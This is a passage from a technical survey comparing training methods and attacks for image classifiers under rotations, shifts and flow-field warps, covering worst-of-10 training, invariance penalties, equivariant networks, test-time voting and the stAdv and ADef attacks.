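Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15 networks and five datasets, which included traffic signs, house numbers and faces. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified every tested version of it correctly. With rotation, translation and shear, average accuracy was 4.84% for standard training, 65.75% for random augmentation and 75.33% for worst-of-10. When they added zoom, brightness and contrast and tested 13 of the networks, the averages fell to 0.51%, 43.76% and 59.38%. Worst-of-10's lead over random augmentation grew from about 10 to 16 points with the larger set of transformations.

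Engstrom and colleagues had conjectured that a better inner search would improve the results further. Gao and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, Sensei, which keeps ten sets of parameters per image from one pass through the data to the next, whereas worst-of-10 starts over each time. Sensei makes new candidates by changing one parameter at random or by combining parameters from two sets, such as the rotation from one and the shift from the other, and it trains on the candidate with the highest loss. It raised the two averages to 79.89% and 65.99% with about the same amount of computation. Natural accuracy rose on four of the five datasets but fell from 92.8% to 89.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

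Increasing the number of candidates per visit had diminishing returns. On one CIFAR-10 network, going from 3 to 10 candidates raised accuracy under all transformations from 61.7% to 67.9%, while going from 10 to 30 added only 2.2 points and nearly tripled the training time. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) similarly reports that five times as many forward passes took about five times as long and gained little.

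Other comparisons favour worst-case training less clearly. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that, on pictures with a natural upright position, adversarial training against rotations improved worst-case accuracy but gave clearly lower natural and average accuracy than augmentation. On skin-lesion photographs, which have no natural upright position, the gaps between natural, average and worst-case accuracy were much smaller. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022), which shares much of its text with the earlier paper, adds that adversarial training was only marginally more robust than augmentation on bird photographs. The two methods also used different interpolation, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Even so, Engstrom's ImageNet figures are not enough to conclude that worst-case training involves no trade-off.

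Recent work applies the selection step to changes other than rotations and shifts. *MANTIS* (2026) uses it for fake-news detection, training on whichever rewritten version of an article has the highest loss. *ActiveAugment* (Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) chooses between kinds of augmentation, such as flips, rotations, noise and blur. It scores each candidate by how uncertain the network is about it, multiplied by how far it moves the network's internal features compared with the batch average. The network then trains on the original and the top-scoring candidate. The method beat three standard augmentation recipes on transformed test images, mostly by small margins and mainly when there were few training images (the sets ranged from 10 to 800). On untransformed natural images, it was only competitive with them.

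Part of that advantage may come from the test, which uses the same transformations that ActiveAugment trains on. When Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi left one transformation out of training and tested on it, the gains shrank. Their training loss also has a term, missing from the standard recipes, that pulls images of the same class together. The test also averages over transformations, so it doesn't measure worst-case accuracy.

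### Training on a wider range, or with different corners

Engstrom and colleagues also trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%, and tested on the original range. On CIFAR-10, this raised grid accuracy from 58.90% to 61.69% with augmentation and from 69.17% to 71.15% with worst-of-10. This is probably because a 30-degree rotation lies at the edge of the original range, where training examples come from only one side.

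On ImageNet, the wider range improved augmentation by one point, but it lowered worst-of-10 from 52.76% to 50.23%, and natural accuracy from 76.14% to 74.64%. Only $0.75^3$, or 42%, of the wider range lies inside the test range, so about six of every ten draws fall outside it. The draw with the highest loss will often be one of those six, and the network then trains on an image that the test never contains.

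Augmentation is worse when its range misses the attack altogether. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* reports that networks trained with augmentation were less robust than networks with standard training, and attributes this to the augmentation not representing the affine transformations in the attack.

Even the filling of the empty corners has to match. Engstrom and colleagues trained augmented CIFAR-10 networks with black corners or with mirrored content, and tested each with both:

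| Corners in training | Grid accuracy, black corners | Grid accuracy, mirrored corners |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirrored | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Both, at random | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Worst-case accuracy falls by 12 to 19 points when the network is trained with one kind of corner and tested with another. Accuracy under random rotations falls by only about three points, so testing with those alone would largely miss the problem. Part of what the network learns from augmentation is evidently how to handle one kind of corner, and mixing the two kinds in training recovers most of the loss.

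### Fine-tuning and augmentation with ManiFool

ManiFool, the gradient method for finding the smallest transformation that changes a label, can also supply training images. Kanbak and colleagues trained an already trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for five more passes through the data, at half the learning rate, on images that ManiFool had transformed until the label changed. For comparison, they continued training one network on random transformations, set to the median size of ManiFool's, and another on the original images. After the first extra pass, the invariance score had risen from 1.13 to 1.78 with ManiFool and to 1.55 with random transformations, and had fallen to 1.10 with the original images. Random transformations gave about two thirds of ManiFool's gain. Test accuracy fell by 0.6%.

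The fine-tuned network also made considerably fewer errors on random transformations. Becoming harder for ManiFool to search cannot explain that improvement, though it could explain good results on the scores above, which ManiFool also computed.

Engstrom and colleagues judged this fine-tuning less effective than worst-of-10 and attributed the difference to the many local maxima where gradient searches get stuck. However, the two sets of results use different measures, and the fine-tuning lasted five extra passes, whereas worst-of-10 was used to train from scratch. It may matter as much that Kanbak and colleagues trained on a dataset of transformed images built beforehand, while worst-of-10 searches again each time it visits an image. Gao and colleagues tested a similar two-stage procedure without gradients. They generated transformed images that fooled a finished network, added the worst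 ones to the training set, and trained for five more passes. On CIFAR-10 this reached 43.72% under all transformations, against 70.70% for their search during training, though this comparison is also complicated by the difference in training length.

Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, used ManiFool on medical images, where data are scarce. They ran it against a separate network, stepped each transformation back to just before the label changed, and mixed the resulting images with the originals in equal parts. On Dermofit, a set of 1,300 skin-lesion photographs, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 81.3% on ordinary test images, compared with 78.6% for random augmentation. Under random affine transformations (which include scaling and shearing), it reached 79.0%, compared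 with 69.6% for random augmentation. On mammograms, the gain on ordinary test images ranged from zero to under two points.

The random augmentation in this comparison used only rotations and flips, while ManiFool could use any affine transformation. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from the wider range of transformations rather than from the search. Paschali and colleagues did not search for worst cases in testing, so their results don't show how the networks would perform against an adversary.

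### Voting over random transformations at test time

A network that fails on a few isolated angles will often be right a few degrees away. Engstrom and colleagues exploited this without changing the training at all. They transform the incoming picture several times at random, by up to 15 degrees and 5% of the image size, and output the most frequent label. The cost is one forward pass per vote. The number after worst-of-10 is the largest rotation in training:

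| | Training | Natural accuracy: single, vote | Grid accuracy: single, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3%, 98.7% | 26.0%, 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6%, 80.4% | 2.8%, 7.9% |
| | Augmentation | 90.0%, 92.7% | 58.9%, 69.7% |
| | Worst-of-10 (40°) | 91.0%, 93.4% | 71.2%, 81.5% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0%, 73.2% | 31.4%, 40.2% |
| | Augmentation | 66.0%, 72.4% | 32.9%, 44.5% |
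| | Worst-of-10 (30°) | 76.1%, 74.9% | 52.8%, 56.5% |

Voting works if the individual votes are reliable. The standard CIFAR-10 network classifies only 61% of randomly transformed images correctly, and voting lowers its natural accuracy by 12 points while raising its grid accuracy by 5. On MNIST, voting lowers both accuracies for the standard network. If the adversary has already rotated a digit by 30 degrees, some votes come from images rotated by as much as 45 degrees, which were not in this network's training data. For the same reason, CIFAR-10 networks trained on the 40-degree range gain more from voting than those trained on the 30-degree range.

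Voting also recovers about two thirds of the ten points of accuracy lost to augmentation on ImageNet. This supports the idea that the augmented network handles upright pictures less well than slightly tilted ones.

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, combine the copies before the network predicts a label. They shift the image by a few whole pixels in every direction, compute the network's internal feature map for each copy, shift the maps back into alignment and average them. For shifts of up to 3 pixels, this takes 49 forward passes. They tested the method against pixel perturbations on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 46.4% to 55.2%, or to 52.4% when the attacker knew all the shifts and could compute gradients through them. Natural accuracy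 barely changed. They did not test the method against rotations or shifts. Averaging over small shifts would probably do little for an image rotated by 30 degrees, since every copy would still be rotated by 30 degrees.

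## Training comparisons: invariance penalties, gradient search and equivariant networks

Voting compensates at test time for a network whose output changes with the image's angle. An invariance penalty addresses the same problem during training by penalizing the network whenever its outputs for an image and its transformed copy differ. Yang and colleagues ran the main experiments on such penalties and compared them with networks designed to handle rotations.

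### Penalties on inconsistent outputs

Let $f(x)$ be the logits, the scores a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities $p_x$. Yang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f(\tilde x),y)+\lambda\,R(f,x,y)\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\tilde x$ is either the original image or its transformed copy, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. With $\lambda=0$ and the worst copy as $\tilde x$, this is plain adversarial training. For an image $x$ with transformed copies $x'$, the three main penalties are:

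- **Squared distance:** $\max_{x'}\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2$.
- **KL divergence:** $\max_{x'}\sum_c p_{x'}(c)\,\ln\dfrac{p_{x'}(c)}{p_x(c)}$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.
- **Logit pairing:** $\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2$, where $x'$ is the copy with the highest cross-entropy loss.

Logit pairing and the squared-distance penalty measure the same distance, but logit pairing searches for the copy that the network classifies worst, while the squared-distance penalty searches for the copy whose logits have moved furthest.

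Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for the upright image and 0.6 for the rotated copy. The cross-entropy loss on the copy is 0.51 and the KL penalty is 0.31. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.1 for both, the penalty would be zero even though both predictions are wrong, so the penalty only works together with the cross-entropy term. The penalty would also be zero if the network gave every image the same output, so $\lambda$ can't be too large. Natural accuracy did fall as Yang and colleagues raised $\lambda$.

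### Grid accuracy with and without a penalty

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32, a small 32-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number digits cut from street photographs. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, tested on the usual 775-point grid, and averaged five training runs per method. A penalised network processes each image and its copy, so it handles twice as many images per update. To compensate, the researchers also trained the unpenalised networks with double-sized batches and reported the better result.

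These are the grid accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Choice of transformed copy | No penalty | KL penalty | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.29% | 73.50% | 71.49% |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17% | 77.34% | 75.90% |
| Worst-of-20 | not reported | 77.52% | 76.78% |
| Spatial PGD | 69.74% | 78.89% | 77.80% |

The KL column uses the original image in the cross-entropy term. The KL penalty reaches 77.47% when the worst-of-10 copy replaces that image, so the choice hardly matters. The squared-distance penalty reaches 77.06% with the same replacement.

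Training with a KL penalty on randomly transformed copies and no search gives higher grid accuracy than worst-of-10 search without a penalty (73.50% against 71.17%), and it takes much less computation. Combining the penalty with the search adds another four points. Increasing the number of draws $k$ from 10 to 20 adds less than one point, so a larger $k$ seems a poor use of computing time here.

On CIFAR-10, the KL penalty lowers natural accuracy slightly, from 91.76% for plain worst-of-10 to 90.41%. On SVHN, it raises grid accuracy from 90.35% to 92.71% without lowering natural accuracy, which is 96.13%, compared with 95.48% for standard training. The SVHN photographs already show house numbers at various angles, and the result fits a theorem by Yang and colleagues that worst-case training need not reduce natural accuracy under such conditions.

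Yang and colleagues chose each penalty's $\lambda$ using grid accuracy on the test images, which makes the penalised results somewhat too high. The test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error of a grid accuracy near 77% is about 0.4 points. Choosing among several values of $\lambda$ could produce a gap as small as the one between the KL and squared-distance penalties, but not a gain of six points. The penalised networks also beat the unpenalised ones over a wide range of $\lambda$. A bigger limitation is that all the images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks were small. Engstrom and colleagues had found that random augmentation behaves quite differently on ImageNet, where Yang and colleagues did not test penalties.

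A later comparison found a much smaller benefit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 0 and 60 degrees. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Augmentation alone reached 49.0%, and adding a squared-distance penalty reached 51.1%. A KL penalty reached 46.6%, with a spread of 4.5 points. On MNIST, the squared-distance penalty raised the result from 93.6% to 95.1%.

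These results probably differ from Yang's because of the training angles. A penalty that compares only 0 and 60 degrees does not directly constrain the angles in between, which make up most of the test, whereas Yang's random draws covered the whole range. The two comparisons also rank the penalties differently, so the evidence that KL works better than squared distance is weak.

### Why a weak attack trains well

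Spatial PGD is a poor attack, yet it gives the best training result on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues used it to train a network without a penalty. Attacking that network with spatial PGD lowered its accuracy only slightly, from a natural accuracy of 91.83% to 89.87%, while the grid search lowered it to 69.74%. Training with spatial PGD works slightly worse than training with worst-of-10 when there is no penalty, but better when there is one. Its best result, 78.93%, comes from a variant that finds the copy with the highest cross-entropy loss and applies the KL penalty to that copy.

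With the KL penalty, the 1.55-point gap between spatial PGD and worst-of-10 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard errors over five runs are 0.07 and 0.19. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the benchmark, where logit pairing reaches 49.30% with worst-of-10, 49.98% with worst-of-20 and 52.58% with spatial PGD. On SVHN the differences are only a few tenths of a point.

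The 78.93% was measured with a grid search, which uses no gradients, so it is not an artefact of networks that are hard to attack only with gradients. Adversarial training sometimes produces such networks by flattening the loss around the training images, which makes gradient attacks fail while other attacks still succeed.

The step sizes are a better clue to why this search is a weak attack. Yang and colleagues start from a random transformation and take five steps of 0.03 for each shift and 0.3 for the angle. These numbers are 1% of the limits of 3 pixels and 30 degrees, so the units are presumably pixels and degrees. If so, the whole search shifts the picture by at most 0.15 pixels in each direction and rotates it by at most 1.5 degrees. That is too little to reach a distant maximum of the loss, so the method is in effect random augmentation followed by a small adjustment to increase the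 loss. Engstrom's 200 steps could cross the entire range of angles, so their failure needed a different explanation.

A small nudge can still have a large effect on training. Take rotations only, with a starting angle $\theta$ drawn uniformly from −30 to 30 degrees, and let $L(\theta)$ be the loss at that angle. Moving uphill by a small angle $\alpha$ changes the average training loss to approximately

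$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[|L'(\theta)|\big],$$

so training also reduces the average slope. The average slope limits how far the loss can vary over the range:

$$\max_\theta L-\min_\theta L\;\le\;\int_{-30}^{30}|L'(\theta)|\,d\theta\;=\;60\,\mathbb{E}\big[|L'(\theta)|\big].$$

A network with a low average loss and gentle slopes everywhere therefore has no high peaks. This could explain why grid accuracy rises from 58.29% with random augmentation to 69.74% with nudges of 1.5 degrees. The argument is a conjecture, and the approximation fails for peaks narrower than the nudge.

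The paper does not explain why spatial PGD overtakes worst-of-10 only when there is a penalty. One possibility is that a penalty leaves fewer failures to find. Worst-of-10 helps most when ten draws have a good chance of hitting a failure, whereas a gradient step uses the slope of the loss every time an image is visited. Worst-of-10 may also keep returning to the hardest corner of the range, while spatial PGD spreads its copies over the whole range, which could suit a penalty meant to make outputs equal everywhere. A simple test would be to train on the worst of ten transformations within 1.5 degrees and 0.15 pixels of a random start. If that worked as well as spatial PGD, the advantage would come from the short search distance rather than the gradient.

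### Other searches during training

Like Gao's genetic algorithm, evolution strategies search without gradients and carry their progress from one pass through the data to the next. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* stores one transformation per image, adds Gaussian noise to its parameters, and keeps the new transformation if it is at least as harmful. It multiplies the noise size by 1.5 after a success and divides it by $1.5^{1/4}$ after a failure, so the size stays stable when one attempt in five succeeds.

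With rotations and shifts on MNIST, the evolution strategy reached a grid accuracy of 86.24% with ten attempts per visit, slightly below worst-of-10's 87.16%. With fifty attempts it reached 90.08%. There was no worst-of-50 network for comparison, so the three-point gain over worst-of-10 may come from the extra attempts rather than the strategy. The strategy became unreliable with six parameters (two shifts, a rotation, a shear and two scale factors). Tested against the worst of 100 random transformations, the worst-of-10 network scored 39.58%, while the evolution strategy averaged 24.14% over three runs because one run failed. A more elaborate version that also learns correlations between the parameters did even worse, and several of its networks ended at 9.8%, about the level of guessing.

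In *Beyond Lp Norms* (MILCOM 2021), Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang question whether training needs to search for the worst transformation. They tested 24 transformations, including rotation, blur, noise and fog, by taking the worst of 50 random settings for each image. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 224 by 224 images, applying one random transformation each time an image was used in training gave about the same natural and worst-case accuracy as training on the worst of 10, with a sixth of the computation. For rotations, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy from 50% to 82.7%.

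This contradicts Engstrom, Gao and Yang, who all found a clear advantage for worst-of-10. The attack may partly explain the difference. Sehwag and colleagues mostly test one kind of transformation at a time, and the worst of 50 draws is a weaker test than a full grid and more likely to miss rare failures. Having only ten classes also makes errors less likely. The result suggests that the search matters less when failures are common enough for random draws to find them.

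Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on full ImageNet, applying a randomly chosen kind of transformation each time an image was used. Average worst-case accuracy over the 24 kinds rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and natural accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. Sehwag's baseline had no augmentation, not even random crops, whereas Engstrom's standard network had crops. This fits the suspicion that missing crops caused the ten-point drop in Engstrom's ImageNet results, but the 24 transformations differ too much from rotations and shifts to confirm it.

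Training on one kind of transformation helped mainly against similar kinds. On full ImageNet, training on a single geometric transformation raised worst-case accuracy under the other geometric ones by about 10 points on average. When the training and test transformations came from different groups, such as training on geometry and testing on weather, accuracy fell by an average of 0.25 points.

*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) proposes a method that falls between drawing transformations at random and searching for the one that maximizes the loss. It samples transformations with a Markov chain, in which each draw depends on the previous one, and adjusts during training whether and how much to augment. The paper tests the method on standard CIFAR augmentation benchmarks, which do not show how it compares with worst-of-10 training against an adversary.

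All these methods require a formula for the transformation. A rotation has one, but a change of weather does not. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaces the formula with a model of natural variation $G(x,\delta)$, which turns an image $x$ into a changed version that depends on the parameters $\delta$:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}L\big(w,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

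If $G$ rotates the image and $\delta$ is the angle, this is the spatial adversarial training described above. For changes without a formula, a neural network can learn $G$ from data. Robey also examines reusing a $G$ learned on one dataset to train on another. The approach depends on the quality of $G$, because a search for the highest loss will tend to find settings where $G$ garbles the image, which also makes it hard to classify.

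### Equivariant networks and spatial transformers

Designers can also build some consistency under rotation into a network. In an equivariant network, transforming the input transforms the internal features in a known way. An ordinary convolutional layer has this property for shifts, apart from effects at the borders, because it applies the same filter everywhere. A quarter-turn equivariant layer applies each filter in four orientations. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates the four sets of features and makes them swap places, but doesn't otherwise change them. If the last layer combines the four sets symmetrically, the predicted label does not change.

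Yang and colleagues tested three such designs. G-ResNet44 is equivariant to quarter-turns and mirror reflections. A spatial transformer network has a component that predicts a correction and applies it to the image before classification. An equivariant transformer network does something similar in coordinates where transformations such as rotations become shifts. The table gives grid accuracy with and without random rotations in training:

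| | Network | Without rotations | With rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-32 | 18.85% | 82.60% |
| | G-ResNet44 | 25.12% | 84.9% |
| | Equivariant transformer | 13.15% | 84.21% |
| | Spatial transformer | 36.68% | 79.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 9.52% | 58.29% |
| | G-ResNet44 | 16.85% | 71.64% |

None of the designs comes close to solving the problem without rotated training images. This makes sense for G-ResNet44, whose guarantee covers only quarter-turns and so doesn't apply to any rotation between −30 and 30 degrees except zero. *GMR-Conv* (2025) uses ring-shaped filters to cover the angles between quarter-turns, but it still reports lower accuracy at those angles and attributes part of the loss to the black corners of the rotated images.

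When trained with rotations, G-ResNet44 is 13 points better than the ordinary ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and has a higher natural accuracy, 93.08% against 89.93%. But it has 44 layers instead of 32, and Yang and colleagues did not train an ordinary 44-layer network, so some of the gain may come from the extra depth. A KL penalty on random augmentation gives the plain ResNet-32 a grid accuracy of 73.50% on CIFAR-10 and 90.69% on SVHN, higher than every specialised design in the table. An equivariant network trained with worst-of-10 and a penalty might do better than either network, but Yang and colleagues left that to future work. They also could not train the two transformer designs to more than 86% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10.

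In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) similarly found that neither spatial transformers nor quarter-turn equivariant networks had significantly higher ordinary accuracy on rotated MNIST and CIFAR-10 images than networks trained with augmentation alone.

An earlier test looks more favourable to equivariance. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) rotated images by up to 10 degrees, shifted them by up to 3 pixels, and measured the average share of these transformations that fooled each network. On CIFAR-10, the share was 88.4% for an ordinary ResNet-44 and 70.1% for its equivariant counterpart. On ImageNet, the shares were 6.8% and 5.7% for a different pair of networks. On MNIST, quarter-turn equivariance reduced the share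 from 6.2% to 3.4%, but the share was 20.5% for a network equivariant to all angles.

The CIFAR-10 fooling rates are suspiciously high. Shifts alone fooled the ordinary network 88.8% of the time on average, whereas in Engstrom's test even the worst shift left an accuracy of 66.17%. Dumont and colleagues report that no bird picture fooled the network under more than 20% of the transformations, which they attribute to the network having learned nearly invariant features for birds. A network that labelled almost every transformed picture "bird" would produce the same pattern, because it would be right on birds and wrong on the other nine classes. A mistake in feeding the transformed images to the network could cause that. This explanation is a guess, but it is reason enough not to rely on the 18-point difference.

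### Turning the picture back before classifying it

Yang and colleagues report their highest grid accuracies, 83% to 84% on CIFAR-10, for a two-stage network that could not work the same way in practice. They trained one ResNet-32 to predict the rotation and shift of a transformed image, and a second to classify images, using random augmentation. At test time, the system uses the first network's prediction to undo the adversary's transformation.

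Suppose the adversary rotates an image by 28 degrees and the first network predicts 25. The straightforward correction rotates the received image back by 25 degrees. This resamples the image a second time and adds new empty areas, and it can't restore the content that the first rotation pushed out of the frame. Yang and colleagues also tried subtracting the predicted angle from the adversary's and rotating the original image by the difference, which is 3 degrees in this example. The classifier then gets an almost upright image with nearly all its content intact. A deployed system can't do this because it has neither the original image nor the adversary's settings.

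| | Padding for the predictor | With the shortcut | Turning the received image back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Black | 83.05% | 44.88% |
| | Reflected | 84.31% | 42.84% |
| SVHN | Black | 90.95% | 64.91% |
| | Reflected | 90.28% | 59.68% |

Only the right-hand column matters for defence. On CIFAR-10, its figure is more than 13 points below the 58.29% that the same kind of classifier reaches without correction. The first network evidently predicts the transformation well, since the shortcut would fail otherwise, and the drop comes from transforming the image twice. A classifier trained on images that had been rotated and then rotated back might do better, but Yang and colleagues trained theirs on images transformed only once.

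Recent methods that first correct the image run into related problems. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) notes that pixels lost at the corners can change the predicted correction itself. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) fit a spatial transformer to vision transformers and fill the gaps with reflected content. They predict rotation, scale and shear separately and keep each within fixed limits so that the correction cannot collapse the picture into a line.

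The tests used photographs of moths from Europe and Ecuador, with results averaged over rotated, scaled and sheared versions. Plain augmentation reached 95.1% and 70.7% on the two sets, the original spatial transformer design reached 94.6% and 65.4%, and the best versions of the new design reached 96.5% and 72.8%. Correction can therefore do slightly better than augmentation on average, but these tests do not measure how often an adversary could find an angle at which it fails.

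### Equivariant networks in 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons of equivariance with augmentation mostly use quarter-turns, which move whole pixels and so avoid interpolation and black corners. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares an ordinary and an equivariant version of Mamba, a network that processes image patches as a sequence, on 100 ImageNet classes. When trained with random rotations of up to 180 degrees, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 85.00% to 86.50% across the four quarter-turns. Training with rotations lowered its accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. The equivariant network's accuracy stayed between 88.44% and 88.58%.

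These figures are accuracies at each angle, not worst-case accuracies. The ordinary network's worst-case accuracy over the four turns could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%, depending on how often it misclassifies the same pictures at different angles. A network with exactly the same output at all four turns has equal average and worst-case accuracy. This is the clearest advantage of equivariance for worst-case robustness, but it applies only to the turns built into the network.

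*GC-LIF* (2026) tests equivariance in spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses, and in non-spiking ones. An ordinary convolutional network trained without rotated images lost between 19 and 59 points of accuracy on quarter-turned images, depending on the dataset. Training on rotated images recovered much of this loss, but not all of it. On all five datasets, an equivariant spiking network trained without rotated images was more accurate than a non-equivariant spiking network trained with them.

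Part of an equivariant network's advantage over an augmented one may come from extra computation at test time. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) studies an equivariant model that averages over all rotated versions of its input. An augmented model that processed only one version did worse. When it also averaged over the rotated versions at test time, it matched the equivariant model exactly in all 245 comparisons where both runs finished. For this simple design, the two methods are the same computation. This suggests that comparisons between equivariant and augmented networks should let the augmented network average or vote too.

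The amount of training data matters too. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a quarter-turn equivariant version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and measured ordinary accuracy on nine datasets. Trained from scratch, it beat the original by 10.26 points on average, while adding quarter-turns to the original's training images lowered accuracy by 7.71 points. The equivariant network's advantage shrank as the datasets grew, and on that trend would reach zero at about 267,000 images. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the equivariant one was 2.84 points worse.

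*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) adds rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to a network but tests its robustness to small adversarial pixel changes instead of rotations. The 2019 results of Yang and colleagues therefore remain the most direct comparison for worst-case rotations between the quarter-turns, and they favour a plain network trained with augmentation and a penalty.

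## Flow-field warps: attacks and training experiments

A flow field has 2,048 parameters on a 32 by 32 image. Grid search is infeasible because even two candidate values per parameter would give $2^{2048}$ warps to test. Attackers therefore use gradients to search for harmful warps. This method worked badly for rotations and shifts but works well for flow fields.

### stAdv: a classification loss and a smoothness penalty

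Xiao and colleagues call their attack stAdv. Let $\omega_p$ be the displacement vector of pixel $p$, $x^{\omega}$ the warped image, and $z_c$ the network's logit for class $c$. The attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and looks for the flow field that minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x^{\omega})-z_t(x^{\omega}),\;0\Big)\;+\;\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\|\omega_p-\omega_q\|_2 ,$$

where $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$. The first term is the lead of the strongest other class over $t$, and it drops to zero once $t$ wins. The second term, a form of total variation, adds up how differently neighbouring pixels move. The weight $\tau$ balances the two and is 0.05 in the main experiments.

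Suppose one pixel moves by one pixel width while its four neighbours stay put. The sum counts each of the four pairs twice, so the penalty is $0.05\times 8=0.4$, and the move lowers the total loss only if it reduces the rival's lead by more than 0.4. If the whole picture shifts by five pixels, the penalty is zero because no pixel moves relative to its neighbours.

Xiao and colleagues solve the problem with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, and choose each step length with a line search.

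stAdv made three undefended MNIST networks predict the chosen wrong class in at least 99.95% of cases. Against undefended CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded in 99.56% of cases on a ResNet-32 and 98.84% on a much larger wide ResNet. The displacements were largest along the edges of objects, since moving a pixel within an area of uniform colour changes nothing.

To find out whether the warps were visible, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people pairs of photographs, an original and its warped version, side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, participants chose the warped image 47.01% of the time (±1.96 points), where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Because the question was about realism, a participant could notice a difference and still find both pictures realistic. The study used only photographs from a set resembling ImageNet, 299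 pixels wide. Warps of 28-pixel digits were much larger by Xiao's own measure of average displacement, and nobody tested those on people.

### ADef: small steps towards the decision boundary

ADef, the attack by Alaifari and colleagues, looks for a small warp directly. Let $m(\omega)$ be the logit of a rival class minus the logit of the correct class for the warped image. It starts out negative, and the label changes when it reaches zero. For small displacements,

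$$m(\omega)\approx m(0)+\sum_p d_p\cdot\omega_p ,$$

where the vector $d_p$ is the change in $m$ per unit of movement of pixel $p$. It is the product of two things: how much $m$ depends on the pixel's value, and how steeply the image changes at that point. Many flow fields bring the right-hand side to zero. The smallest in the least-squares sense is

$$\omega_p=-\frac{m(0)}{\sum_q\|d_q\|_2^2}\;d_p .$$

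For example, an image might have only two movable pixels, each free to move in one direction, with $m(0)=-2$ and sensitivities of 3 and 1. The formula moves them by 0.6 and 0.2 pixels, which raises $m$ by $3\times0.6+1\times0.2=2$, to exactly zero.

This field can be jagged, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian filter and rescales it so that the linear equation still holds. It then warps the image and, if the predicted label hasn't changed, computes a new step from the warped image. If there are several candidate classes, it takes the step with the smallest maximum displacement. If the search settles on the boundary between two classes, ADef increases the total warp by 10% or 20% to cross it.

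Alaifari and colleagues count an attack as successful if the predicted label changes and no pixel has moved more than 3 pixels in total. ADef succeeded on 99.85% and 99.51% of correctly classified images for two MNIST networks, and on 98.94% and 99.78% for the ImageNet networks Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. It needed four to seven steps on average. The largest displacement in a successful warp averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on MNIST and just under 0.6 on ImageNet.

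### Why gradients work for warps

These success rates show that gradients find harmful warps on undefended networks, and that the warps are close to the original image. Zhang and Wang draw the same contrast with Engstrom's rotation results in *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019). Their gradient attack lowers a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1% without moving any pixel by more than 0.3 pixels.

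The linear approximation above suggests why such small movements are enough. If every pixel may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the best warp moves each pixel in its own most harmful direction and raises $m$ by about $\varepsilon\sum_p\|d_p\|_2$. A shift moves all pixels the same way, so contributions that point in different directions cancel, and $m$ rises by at most about $\varepsilon\,\|\sum_p d_p\|_2$. If the $d_p$ were 1,024 vectors of equal length and random direction, the warp would raise $m$ about 36 times as much as the shift. Real gradients are not random, so this figure is only illustrative. Still, the approximation fits the observation that a warp can succeed within a fraction of a pixel, where the gradient at the starting point is still a good guide, while a rotation has to move through a range in which the loss rises and falls many times.

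Engstrom's explanation, that a search with many parameters rarely gets stuck, is compatible with this one, and neither is proved. Testing them separately would require an experiment that varies the number of parameters while keeping the displacements equally small.

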